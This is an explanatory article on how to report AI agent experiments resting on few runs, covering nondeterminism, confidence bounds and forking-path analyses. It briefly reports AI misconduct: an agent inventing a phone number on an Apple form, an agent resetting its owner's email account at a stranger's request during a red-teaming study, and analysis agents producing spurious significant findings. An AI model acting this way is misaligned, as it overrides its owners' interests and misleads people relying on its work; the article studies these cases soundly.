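# How to report AI agent experiments that rest on one run or a few

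## What a run is, and why identical runs differ

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a file editor. Researchers run experiments on agents to find out what they can do, how often they fail, and whether one model or setup works better than another. Many of these experiments take too long or cost too much to repeat often, so a published result may rest on a single attempt, or on three. Agents usually don't do the same thing every time, even under the same conditions, so the conclusions that a few attempts can support depend on how much the attempts vary and why.

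*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent's attempt to fix a small bug in the software library edk2-pytool-library. A function was documented as returning file paths with forward slashes, but it returned them with backslashes. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug. At step 23 it changed one line of source code, which was the whole fix. It then spent another 22 steps testing before it stopped.

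At each of those 45 steps, the model read the conversation so far and wrote text that included a command. An ordinary program outside the model executed the command, added the output to the conversation and called the model again. That program, the scaffold (sometimes called a harness), also supplies the prompts, the tools, any memory and the rules for stopping. The agent is the model and the scaffold together, so the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start, here all 45 steps. The raw log is the full record of a run: the model's inputs and outputs, every tool call with its result, and the grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from the company that makes the Claude models, uses "trial" for a run and "transcript" for the log.

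Some projects are too long for a single run. In early 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents wrote a compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Each session began in a clean environment with no memory of the others, but it started by copying the shared code and could read the progress notes that earlier sessions had left. A series in which each step or session continues from what the last one left is a chain. A bad design choice in an early session can still be in the code hundreds of sessions later, so the sessions are closer to one attempt at writing a compiler than to 2,000 independent attempts.

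### What repetition costs

Carlini's one attempt cost just under $20,000. Ten would have cost about $200,000 and, one after another, taken twenty weeks.

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, are cheaper per task but have many tasks. SWE-bench Verified, the one that comes up most in this subject, consists of 500 reported bugs and requests from real Python projects, and a fix counts if the project's tests pass afterwards. Running it once costs $715 to $935 with the three frontier models whose prices Shi and colleagues collected, and running a related benchmark once costs $2,270 with one of them. Longer tasks cost far more. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $397 per task and about $30,581 for all 77 tasks. To save money, they capped each run at three hours, whereas Terminal-Bench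 4.0, another set of command-line tasks, allows eight hours per task. They scored 1,145 runs for 15 models, or about one run per model per task.

Single runs are often a reasonable way to save money, but not always. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a test of scientific research agents, reports single-run scores without error bars and cites prohibitive cost. The whole experiment, with ten models and 1,295 questions, cost about $350. A second pass would have brought the total to roughly $700, still less than one pass of a frontier model over SWE-bench Verified. To keep its single runs stable, the paper instead relies on temperature 0, a setting that many people assume removes chance from a model's output.

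### How two runs part ways

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and then draws a token at random according to them. With z for the scores and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

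*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. Two runs that reach this point will make the same move 47% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and the two runs then make the same move about 76% of the time.

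Most tokens in real text are much more predictable than that, but a run contains many tokens. If two runs agree on each token with probability 0.99, the chance that they are still identical is 0.37 after 100 tokens and under 1% after 500.

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token. Two runs should then be identical, and they can be on a machine that one person fully controls. On the servers that most experiments use, they often differ because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds each sum back to 100, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows for the number formats that language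 models use. The order of the additions affects the last digits of the scores, and when two tokens are almost tied, those digits determine which token the software takes.

The order of additions can change between two identical requests because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it groups the additions. Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, in a 2025 analysis quoted by Willison (2025), say the primary reason nearly all such services give varying output is that the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it. An experimenter using a hosted model can neither see nor control that load. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still starts from the observation that, at temperature 0, a prompt can produce different tokens when run alone than when run in a batch.

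Identical runs can also differ because of their tools. A web page changes, a test times out on a busy machine, or an installer fetches a newer version of a package. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, lists such version changes among the defects that agent benchmarks develop after release. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors when the system killed any run that exceeded its memory allowance even for a moment, against 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher under the loosest limits than under the strictest. That gap comes from a changed setting rather than chance, but two teams could easily use different limits while believing they had run the same test. Anthropic's engineers have also noticed pass rates moving with the time of day, probably because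 the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but they have not measured the effect.

Even a small difference of this kind can change the rest of a run, because it becomes part of what the model reads next. A different token can lead to a different command, and the result of that command affects every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example in which the same model, at temperature 0, was run twice on the same task. The task was to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django so that a program could loop over its pages directly. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model guessed which file to search and searched only that file, then inserted the new code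 in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

These two runs show that one run can pass a task and another fail it under identical settings, even at the supposedly deterministic temperature. They can't establish that token 94 decided the outcome, because both runs had many more chances to go right or wrong after they diverged. Testing that would require restarting many runs from each version of the sentence and comparing how often they succeed.

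Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes the draws repeat if the scores are the same. It doesn't stop batches or web pages from changing between runs, so runs with the same seed can still differ.

### How far the scores spread

The standard deviation measures how much results vary. It is the typical distance of a result from the mean, or average. Suppose five identical runs of a benchmark score 29, 30, 31, 32 and 33 percent. The mean is 31 percent, and the distances from it are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of these distances add up to 10. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 2.5, and the square root of that is about 1.6 percentage points. When the results come from repeating the same configuration, as they do here, this is the run-to-run standard deviation.

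The usual score for an agent is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Most researchers run each task once and report the fraction solved. That fraction is an estimate of pass@1, but papers tend to report it as pass@1 itself.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how good an estimate it is. They took three models and two scaffolds, which makes six agents, and ran each agent at two temperatures: the one the model's makers recommend, and 0. Each of the twelve configurations went through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. One scaffold, nano-agent, was their own minimal program, which none of the models could have met in training. The other, R2E-Gym, was the one in which one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, had been trained. Seven of the twelve configurations came out like this, in percent of tasks solved:

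| Model | Scaffold | Temperature | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 to 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 to 25.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8 to 32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2 to 21.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 31.6 to 37.0 |
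| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 17.0 to 21.6 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8 to 65.0 |

Across all twelve, the gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Papers report improvements as small as 2 or 3 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviations at that setting ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and three of the six agents had the deviations above 1.5 that the paper's abstract mentions. The deviation was larger at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting for four agents and the same for two. I would not read much into the increases, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 can also lower an agent's score. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower in one scaffold and 15 points lower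 in the other.

The logs fit the mechanism described above. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the 5th token after the shared prompt with random sampling, and by the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were the 9th and 32nd tokens. Removing the random draw delayed divergence by a few dozen tokens in runs of thousands of tokens, and in general the runs diverged within the first few percent of their length.

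The standard deviation of 1.5 points is modest because the score is an average over 500 tasks, in which lucky and unlucky results largely cancel. With fewer tasks they cancel less. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so 77 tasks of a similar mix would give about 3.8 points. On a single task nothing cancels, and the result is a pass or a fail, as with the Paginator.

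These numbers may not carry over to other agents. All three models have openly downloadable weights, and none is near today's frontier. Two are mid-sized, with 32 billion parameters, and the third has 123 billion, which the paper counts as large. The tasks were all coding tasks, and neither scaffold shortened or summarised the conversation as it grew, which many working systems do. A stronger agent that solves nearly every task has less room to vary, so its spread on this benchmark could well be smaller. On harder tasks, where it succeeds perhaps half the time, I see no reason to expect a smaller spread. Bjarnason and colleagues suspect that results vary more on longer tasks, because early differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this.

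Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) later found the same thing with other models and a different kind of score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, they had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six combinations of scaffold and model 52 times. Without ten runs that broke the task's data rules, the six mean scores lay within 0.0095 of one another, while the typical standard deviation within one combination was 0.0107. Two runs of the same agent therefore tended to differ by more than the mean scores of the best and worst agents did.

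If a team had run Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 only once, it could have published a score of 19.8 percent or 25.2 percent with the same methods section. The published score is one draw from a distribution, and a reader who has only that score cannot tell how wide the distribution is or where in it the draw fell.

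## Deciding what a single run can support

One run doesn't show how results vary between runs, and how much that matters depends on what the report claims. A single success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, but it is very little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Many reports mistakenly describe something an agent did once as what it typically does.

### One app, published once

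Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent publish an app on Apple's App Store. The task needed little programming but a lot of paperwork. The agent had to write a simple iPhone app, sign it with the right certificates, post a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms, submit the app and deal with any objections from Apple's reviewers. It used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for long-running tasks. The team gave it full control of a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They told it that this was an evaluation, that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, and that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

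The team first did two dry runs, stopping both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. These runs exposed bugs in the scaffold, which the team fixed. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50.

In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later without objection.

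The earlier essay version of the paper, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, lists five times that humans stepped in. The team approved a two-factor login prompt, which Apple blocks software from clicking. They also logged in to the developer account, restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and gave the final approval for release that Apple's policy requires. The fifth time, the agent could not find credentials that the team had already given it. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored key and continued without logging in. The team counted only this intervention as unnecessary. They say that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call.

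The agent also made a mistake that nobody stepped in to correct. On Apple's form, the agent entered a phone number reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for a real one. The team noticed only when they reviewed the log. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page has a screenshot with visible formatting errors.

The run cost about $1,000, of which about $25 went to development and submission. Nearly all the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, the agent handed these checks to subagents and began keeping shorter memory files, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

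### Six kinds of claim

A report could use this one run to support six kinds of claim, and each is easy to overstate.

| Claim | A sentence the run supports | A sentence that overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | In one run, Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw got a simple app onto the App Store with five human interventions, one of them avoidable. | AI agents can publish apps on their own. |
| Best performance reached | The best result in one full attempt, at a cost of about $1,000, was a working app with minor defects. | A simple app is the most that this agent can publish. |
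| Rate | The agent succeeded in one of one attempts (95% interval: 2.5% to 100%). | The agent reliably publishes apps. |
| Comparison | Opus 4.6 published an app; no other model attempted the task. | Opus 4.6 is the best model for publishing apps. |
| Cause | The agent invented a phone number after the team told it that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, which may have contributed. | Penalising requests for help made the agent invent a phone number. |
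| Absence | Apple's reviewers raised no objection to the one app that the agent submitted. | Apple's reviewers do not object to apps that agents write. |

An existence claim is a claim that something happened at least once under stated conditions. One run is enough to support it, provided that the log is genuine and the event was what the report describes. The conditions are part of the claim, so they have to be accurate too. Here, "on their own" is wrong because humans stepped in five times, and "AI agents" is wrong because the team tested only one agent.

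A claim about an agent's best performance also needs the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 96 percent chance in thirty. If the report leaves out the failures, readers can't tell a success that took thirty attempts from one that took a single attempt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to peer review, report the acceptances and never disclose the rejections. They also cite the makers of AI Scientist-v2, who did disclose that they entered three manuscripts at a workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. In the App Store experiment, the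 dry runs ended before submission, so the published app came from the only full attempt, although the team had rehearsed the earlier part.

The best result so far is only a lower bound on what the agent can do, since a second attempt or a larger budget might produce something better.

A rate claim is a claim about how often something happens, such as an agent's true success rate p on one task. The exact 95 percent interval for p leaves out values that would make a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5 percent likely. A single run succeeds with probability p, so one success rules out only values below 2.5 percent and leaves an interval of 2.5 to 100 percent. One failure leaves 0 to 97.5 percent. Three successes in three runs still leave 29 to 100 percent, because 0.292³ is about 0.025. A single pass through a 500-task benchmark produces 500 outcomes,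 so it estimates the average success rate far more precisely, but not the rate on any one task.

A wide interval can still be useful. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. If an attempt costs $25 and succeeds with probability p, each published app costs $25/p on average, excluding the cost of checking on the review. Each app would then cost $50 at a success rate of 50 percent, $250 at 10 percent and $1,000 at 2.5 percent. The worry about spam is therefore reasonable over much of the interval, but hardly at its low end.

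One run per agent is nearly useless for comparing agents unless the difference between them is enormous. Suppose one agent succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. If each runs once, only the better agent succeeds in 36 percent of experiments, only the worse one succeeds in 16 percent, and they tie in the other 48 percent. Carlini used the C compiler project to compare successive Claude models. The earliest Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and the compiler from Opus 4.6 compiled the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Luck alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large. But Carlini does not report how many attempts each model had or whether the scaffold stayed the same, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

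Showing that something caused a result requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, and one run doesn't include that comparison. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the agent may have invented the phone number because they had told it about the evaluation, but they say it is hard to be sure. Finding out would take several runs in which the agent is told about the evaluation and several in which it isn't. Causes are sometimes easier to see within a run. The hourly cost fell after the agent changed how it checked on Apple's review by using subagents and shortening its memory files, and it is well understood why smaller prompts cost less. But because the agent made both changes, the fall in cost doesn't show how much each contributed.

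### Claims that something does not happen

Absence is the hardest of the six to establish. Apple raised no objection, so nobody learned how the agent would have handled one. A single run in which an agent did nothing dangerous is equally weak evidence that it would never do anything dangerous.

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that it occurs in none of n runs is (1 − p)^n. When p is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that the behaviour does not occur in a single run, and a 35 percent chance that it does not occur in any of ten runs. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

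The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate after n runs with no events. The bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is one-sided because, with no events observed, the only uncertainty is how high the rate could be. It is 95 percent after one run, 26 percent after ten, about 14 percent after 20 and 1 percent after 300. For all but the smallest n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. At the price of the App Store run, a bound of 14 percent would cost about $20,000 and a bound of 1 percent about $300,000.

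A report can also conclude too much from failed runs. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as if for a conference and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. A further run on one of the questions, with a different model and scaffold, showed nearly all the same weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues take this as an early sign that the best current models "cannot solve" open-ended research questions that take weeks. Even if these had been three repeats of one experiment, no successes in three runs would leave an upper bound of 63 percent on the success rate.

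The logs justify a stronger conclusion than the number of runs alone would. Both of the original agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and dozens of rounds of AI review never led them to change course fundamentally. Because their failures had so much in common, there is reason to expect similar agents to fail in the same way. But both agents left more than half of their budget unspent, and a scaffold that made them use it might have got further, so "cannot" is too strong. The wording in the paper's abstract is better, that the agents "struggle with critical parts of the research lifecycle".

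A single case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, and security researchers look for such cases. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an email account, a lasting memory and a virtual machine on which it could run any command. In one of the eleven case studies, a researcher asked somebody else's agent to keep a fictional password secret, and later pressed it to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it proposed resetting the entire account and did so after getting confirmation. It lost access to its mail and didn't properly verify that the secret was gone.

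That log shows that this agent can wreck its owner's email setup at a stranger's request, but whether it would do so in one such conversation out of two or one out of a thousand is still unknown. Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to establish that serious weaknesses exist, not to estimate failure rates. They could not have calculated a rate from their records anyway, because *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the team did not document every unsuccessful attempt. The team also ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people out of the channels through which an agent takes messages. The case study therefore shows what can happen in a setup like theirs, and an owner who follows the advice may face less risk.

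The failed attempts that the team did record show a limit of the zero-event bound. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before someone found a way. The bound holds only if every run is an independent draw from the same process, but attackers change their method when it fails. Twenty failed attacks therefore bound the success rate of similar attacks, but not of a new method. Others can reuse a working method, so a security team can act on one case without knowing the rate, but someone deciding whether an agent can handle routine email would need the rate.

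### The case for running a long task once

Kapoor and colleagues describe the App Store experiment as an open-world evaluation, a long, realistic task that an agent attempts once or a few times. Humans may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the researchers read the log closely instead of computing an average score. The paper surveys ten such evaluations from early 2025 to March 2026, including Carlini's compiler. The evaluations cost anywhere from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

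The argument for experiments with one run or a few starts from the weaknesses of benchmarks. Developers can train a model for any task that a program can grade, so benchmark scores can overstate what agents manage in real settings. Scores can also understate it, because an agent may fail a task over a CAPTCHA or a small budget, and nobody can stand by to help with hundreds of tasks. A large sample is necessary only for measuring average performance. One success by an agent with generous resources is enough to show the best that agents can do today. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as finding the upper bound of ability, though each success shows only that the upper bound is at least that high.

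People want to know the best case because it may soon be the ordinary case. An ability that is expensive and fragile now could be cheap and common in a year or two, and an early demonstration gives companies and governments time to prepare. Carlini gives the same reason for testing what models "can just barely achieve". This forecast goes beyond the run itself. It is sensible given how quickly agents have improved, but a report should put the result and the forecast in separate sentences, because readers may accept one and doubt the other.

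Kapoor and colleagues concede several limits of open-world evaluations. The most important is that these evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, since with so few runs the variation between identical runs can exceed the difference between agents. One success is also weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go if the success rate is low. Where money allows, they recommend reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or the success rate per dollar. Other groups cannot repeat such an experiment exactly, partly because the internet keeps changing and may later contain the answer. Judging the result requires experts. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself, and no reading of a log that runs to millions of tokens will catch everything.

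A single well-documented run can support an existence claim. The usual objection, that a result with n = 1 is a mere anecdote, is correct for claims about rates and comparisons, and Kapoor and colleagues do not dispute it there. But anecdotes are poor evidence mostly because nobody else can check the story and usually nobody recorded the conditions. The App Store team stated what would count as success, listed the interventions and released the logs, and the app is in Apple's store. Fifty more published apps would help a great deal in estimating the success rate, but they would add almost nothing to the evidence that an agent can get an app published.

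People also tell anecdotes because they are striking, and this selection is harder to get rid of. Even a careful team chooses its task, and may choose one where success is likely or easy to recognise. Teams may also be quicker to publish an experiment that worked. The ten evaluations in the survey therefore show some of what agents have managed, but cannot show how often similar projects fail. Teams can reduce this bias by announcing the task before the run and publishing the outcome either way. The group behind the App Store experiment has at least published a failure since, in Kirgis and colleagues' work on research questions.

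### The dispute over the C compiler

Even a well-documented run can cause a pointless argument if readers can't tell what it was meant to measure. After Carlini's report appeared, *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) described two camps. One saw the compiler as evidence of what autonomous agents can achieve on real systems projects. The other replied that writing a C compiler is a solved problem with many examples in the training data, and that this one still used parts of GCC, the standard open-source compiler.

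Testing the compiler did not settle the argument. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), it translated all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without an error, but joining the translated files into one program failed with 40,784 errors. It also compiled SQLite, a widely used database program, and the resulting database gave correct answers. But a test that took 10.3 seconds when GCC had compiled SQLite without optimisation took more than two hours. Within hours of the compiler's release, a user reported that the example in the project's instructions, a program that prints a greeting, did not compile on a newly installed system. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, considered the project a milestone and a competent textbook implementation, but saw design choices aimed at passing tests and expected it to do poorly on code those tests did not cover.

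Agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task and still produce a compiler that nobody should use. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people disagreed so sharply about the compiler project because it did not make clear whether it was testing the agents' ability to work productively for that long or their ability to produce usable software. They say the same of a web browser that agents built for the company Cursor. They recommend that a report state what ability it measures and what would follow from success.

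That is a little harsh on Carlini, whose post does call the project a capability benchmark. It also lists the compiler's faults, including inefficient output and reliance on GCC, and says it is "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". But all this comes late in the post, after the opening has announced a compiler, written from scratch, that can build Linux. The project's README, *claudes c compiler*, makes matters worse by calling it "a drop-in GCC replacement", although Carlini warns there that the documentation may be wrong and advises against using the code.

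The failed kernel build doesn't refute Carlini's existence claim either, because such a claim covers only the conditions under which the result was obtained. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. A summary that stated its conditions, and that the second camp could have agreed with entirely, might have read: "In one two-week project costing just under $20,000, 16 agents wrote a C compiler that can build a bootable Linux kernel with help from GCC. We were testing how long agents can make progress on a hard, well-specified task, and the compiler is not fit for everyday use."

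## Labelling exploratory findings

A report can word a claim correctly for its number of runs and still mislead if readers can't tell whether the team had the idea before or after seeing the results. A pattern the team predicted and then observed is much stronger evidence than the same pattern noticed afterwards among many others.

### A breakthrough that lasted a day

In the blog post *Scale Matters* (2026), an AI agent called Bob, which runs on the open-source scaffold gptme, reported that 130 written lessons about how to work had improved its performance by 33%. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent attempted nine scenarios, including debugging and writing tests, once with the lessons and once without them. It passed all nine with the lessons and six without. Bob concluded that the lesson system works, and also called for repeated trials "to distinguish signal from noise".

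The next day, Bob repeated the comparison twice. The agent passed eight scenarios both with and without the lessons in the first repeat, and seven both ways in the second. In *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* (2026), Bob withdrew the claim and said the true effect was probably near zero, or too small for single trials to detect. Each trial took about 18 minutes, so ten would have taken about three hours.

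The correction lists every trial, including one from the morning of 7 April in which the agent passed seven of eight scenarios both with and without lessons. Bob published that null result, then added a ninth scenario and changed how the lessons were loaded. In the next comparison, which was the breakthrough, the agent failed three scenarios without lessons, including the new one.

Bob blames the small sample and considers the method sound. But changing the test after a null result creates another opportunity to get a positive result by chance, although such a result was unlikely here. If each of the three scenarios passes half the time regardless of the lessons, all three will pass with the lessons and fail without them in only 1 trial in 64. A small real effect therefore remains possible, but these trials can't settle whether there is one. A later post, *The Six Components Every Coding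 Agent Needs*, still introduces the original number under the heading "The Eval That Changed Everything" before turning to the reruns.

### Why the same runs cannot test the idea

An exploratory finding is a pattern whose only evidence is the data that suggested it. A confirmatory finding is the result of testing a prediction on new runs, after the prediction has been fixed. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) calls exploration "postdiction" and confirmation "prediction", and says it is circular to form a hypothesis from data and then judge it by the same data.

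Suppose a team reads the logs of 40 runs and checks whether any of 20 habits, such as writing a test before editing code, is correlated with success. The team accepts any correlation with a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the chance of a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. If none of the habits matters, each still has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the habits are also independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent.

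The team picks a habit that passed and thinks of a good reason it should help. Testing the habit again on the same 40 runs is pointless because it is certain to pass. On 40 new runs, it would pass 5 percent of the time.

A p-value can be misleading even if a team runs only one test. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude. If the researcher fixes φ beforehand, the p-value is valid. Often the researcher chooses φ after looking at the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)), and different data would have led to a different test.

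Suppose a team adds a memory tool to an agent and finds no overall improvement. It notices that the agent did better on long tasks, which makes sense because long tasks need memory, and it tests that difference. Had the agent done better on short tasks, the team could have explained that too, since the agent had less to look up. The team ran one test and did nothing dishonest, but it had several ways to find an effect. For this reason, Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that knowing how many analyses a team did is not enough to judge whether a p-value is valid, because that also depends on what the team would have done with other data.

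### Free choices in an agent study

The classic demonstration is a real experiment reported in *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), in which students listened to one of two songs. Going by their dates of birth, those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard the other song (p = 0.040). A song can't change a listener's age, and the researchers had produced the result through flexible choices that their first account left out.

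They also simulated experiments with no real effect. Choosing among two related outcome measures and their average raised the rate of false positives from 5 to 9.5 percent. Combining four such choices raised it to 61 percent.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about thirty free choices in experiments on agents. These six come up in almost any agent study:

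| Choice | How it can favour a result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The team rewrites it until the agent does what they expected. | Every version tried |
| Scaffold version | A bad run leads to a bug fix and another attempt, but a good run does not. | The version used in each run |
| Scoring rule | The team gives partial credit after the strict score disappoints. | The score under the original rule too |
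| When to stop | Runs continue until the result looks good. | The rule, and when the team set it |
| Which runs to drop | The team looks for technical faults only in failed runs. | Each dropped run, the reason, and the result with it included |
| Which run to show | The most impressive log becomes the example. | The number of runs and how the team chose |

Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment crossed nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers, giving 2,430 defensible combinations. An index of anchoring, which typically lies between 0.3 and 0.6 for people, ranged from below zero to above 1 across the combinations, so a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

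Those experiments were cheap enough to make searching easy, whereas long agent runs cost too much for anyone to try 2,430 combinations. But a team that has spent $1,000 on a run has a strong reason to rescue it, and can easily decide afterwards that it was only a dry run. Simmons and colleagues mention the same ambiguity about pilot studies.

Optional stopping means deciding whether to continue an experiment after looking at the results so far. It is especially tempting when each run is expensive. In the simulations, researchers started with ten observations per group, tested after each additional one, and stopped when the result was significant or they reached fifty. They found a false effect 22 percent of the time.

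The rule for when to stop also matters with only five runs. For example, if an agent succeeds 40 percent of the time and a team always does five runs, most of the runs will succeed in 32 percent of experiments. If the team instead stops as soon as successes outnumber failures, with a limit of five runs, that figure rises to 54 percent. In those experiments, the team could truthfully report that the agent succeeded in most of its runs, even though it usually fails.

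### Keeping the best of five

It is normal engineering to try several configurations and keep the best one, but the winner's measured score is, on average, higher than its true score. Suppose a team runs five prompts once each on a benchmark. Every prompt has a true score of 31 percent, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues measured for several agents. Typical scores would be 29.3, 30.3, 31.0, 31.7 and 32.7.

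The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is about 1.7 points. The lowest is on average equally far below the mean, so the best of five equally good prompts appears to beat the worst by about 3.5 points. With ten prompts, the best scores on average 2.3 points above the mean, and with twenty, 2.8.

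If the prompts' true scores differ, some of the winner's lead is real. For example, if those scores also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner will lead the average by about 2.5 points, and half of that lead will still be due to chance.

The remedy is to run the winning prompt again and report the new score. The old score should stay out of the average, because the team selected it for being high. If the prompts are equally good, averaging one old run with one new run still gives a result about 0.9 points too high. A report may also give the best score of five, if it labels it as such.

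### How unusual the chosen analysis is

Many teams now ask a coding agent to analyse their results, and the agent makes its own choices about the analysis. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. Honestly testing a fixed hypothesis would give one 5 percent of the time. The request invited a search, so an agent with a precise question should report fewer false positives. But in a reanalysis of real data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search and was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when that analysis was significant.

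Gunsilius and colleagues calculated that ratio by resetting the agent and replaying it on parts of the data, which nobody can do with a human analyst. They also used it to correct the p-value, and in simulations the correction brought the false positive rate back to nearly 5 percent.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, use agents to judge analyses that people have already published. Their m-value is the chance that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data, whereas an m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines new analyses:

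m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

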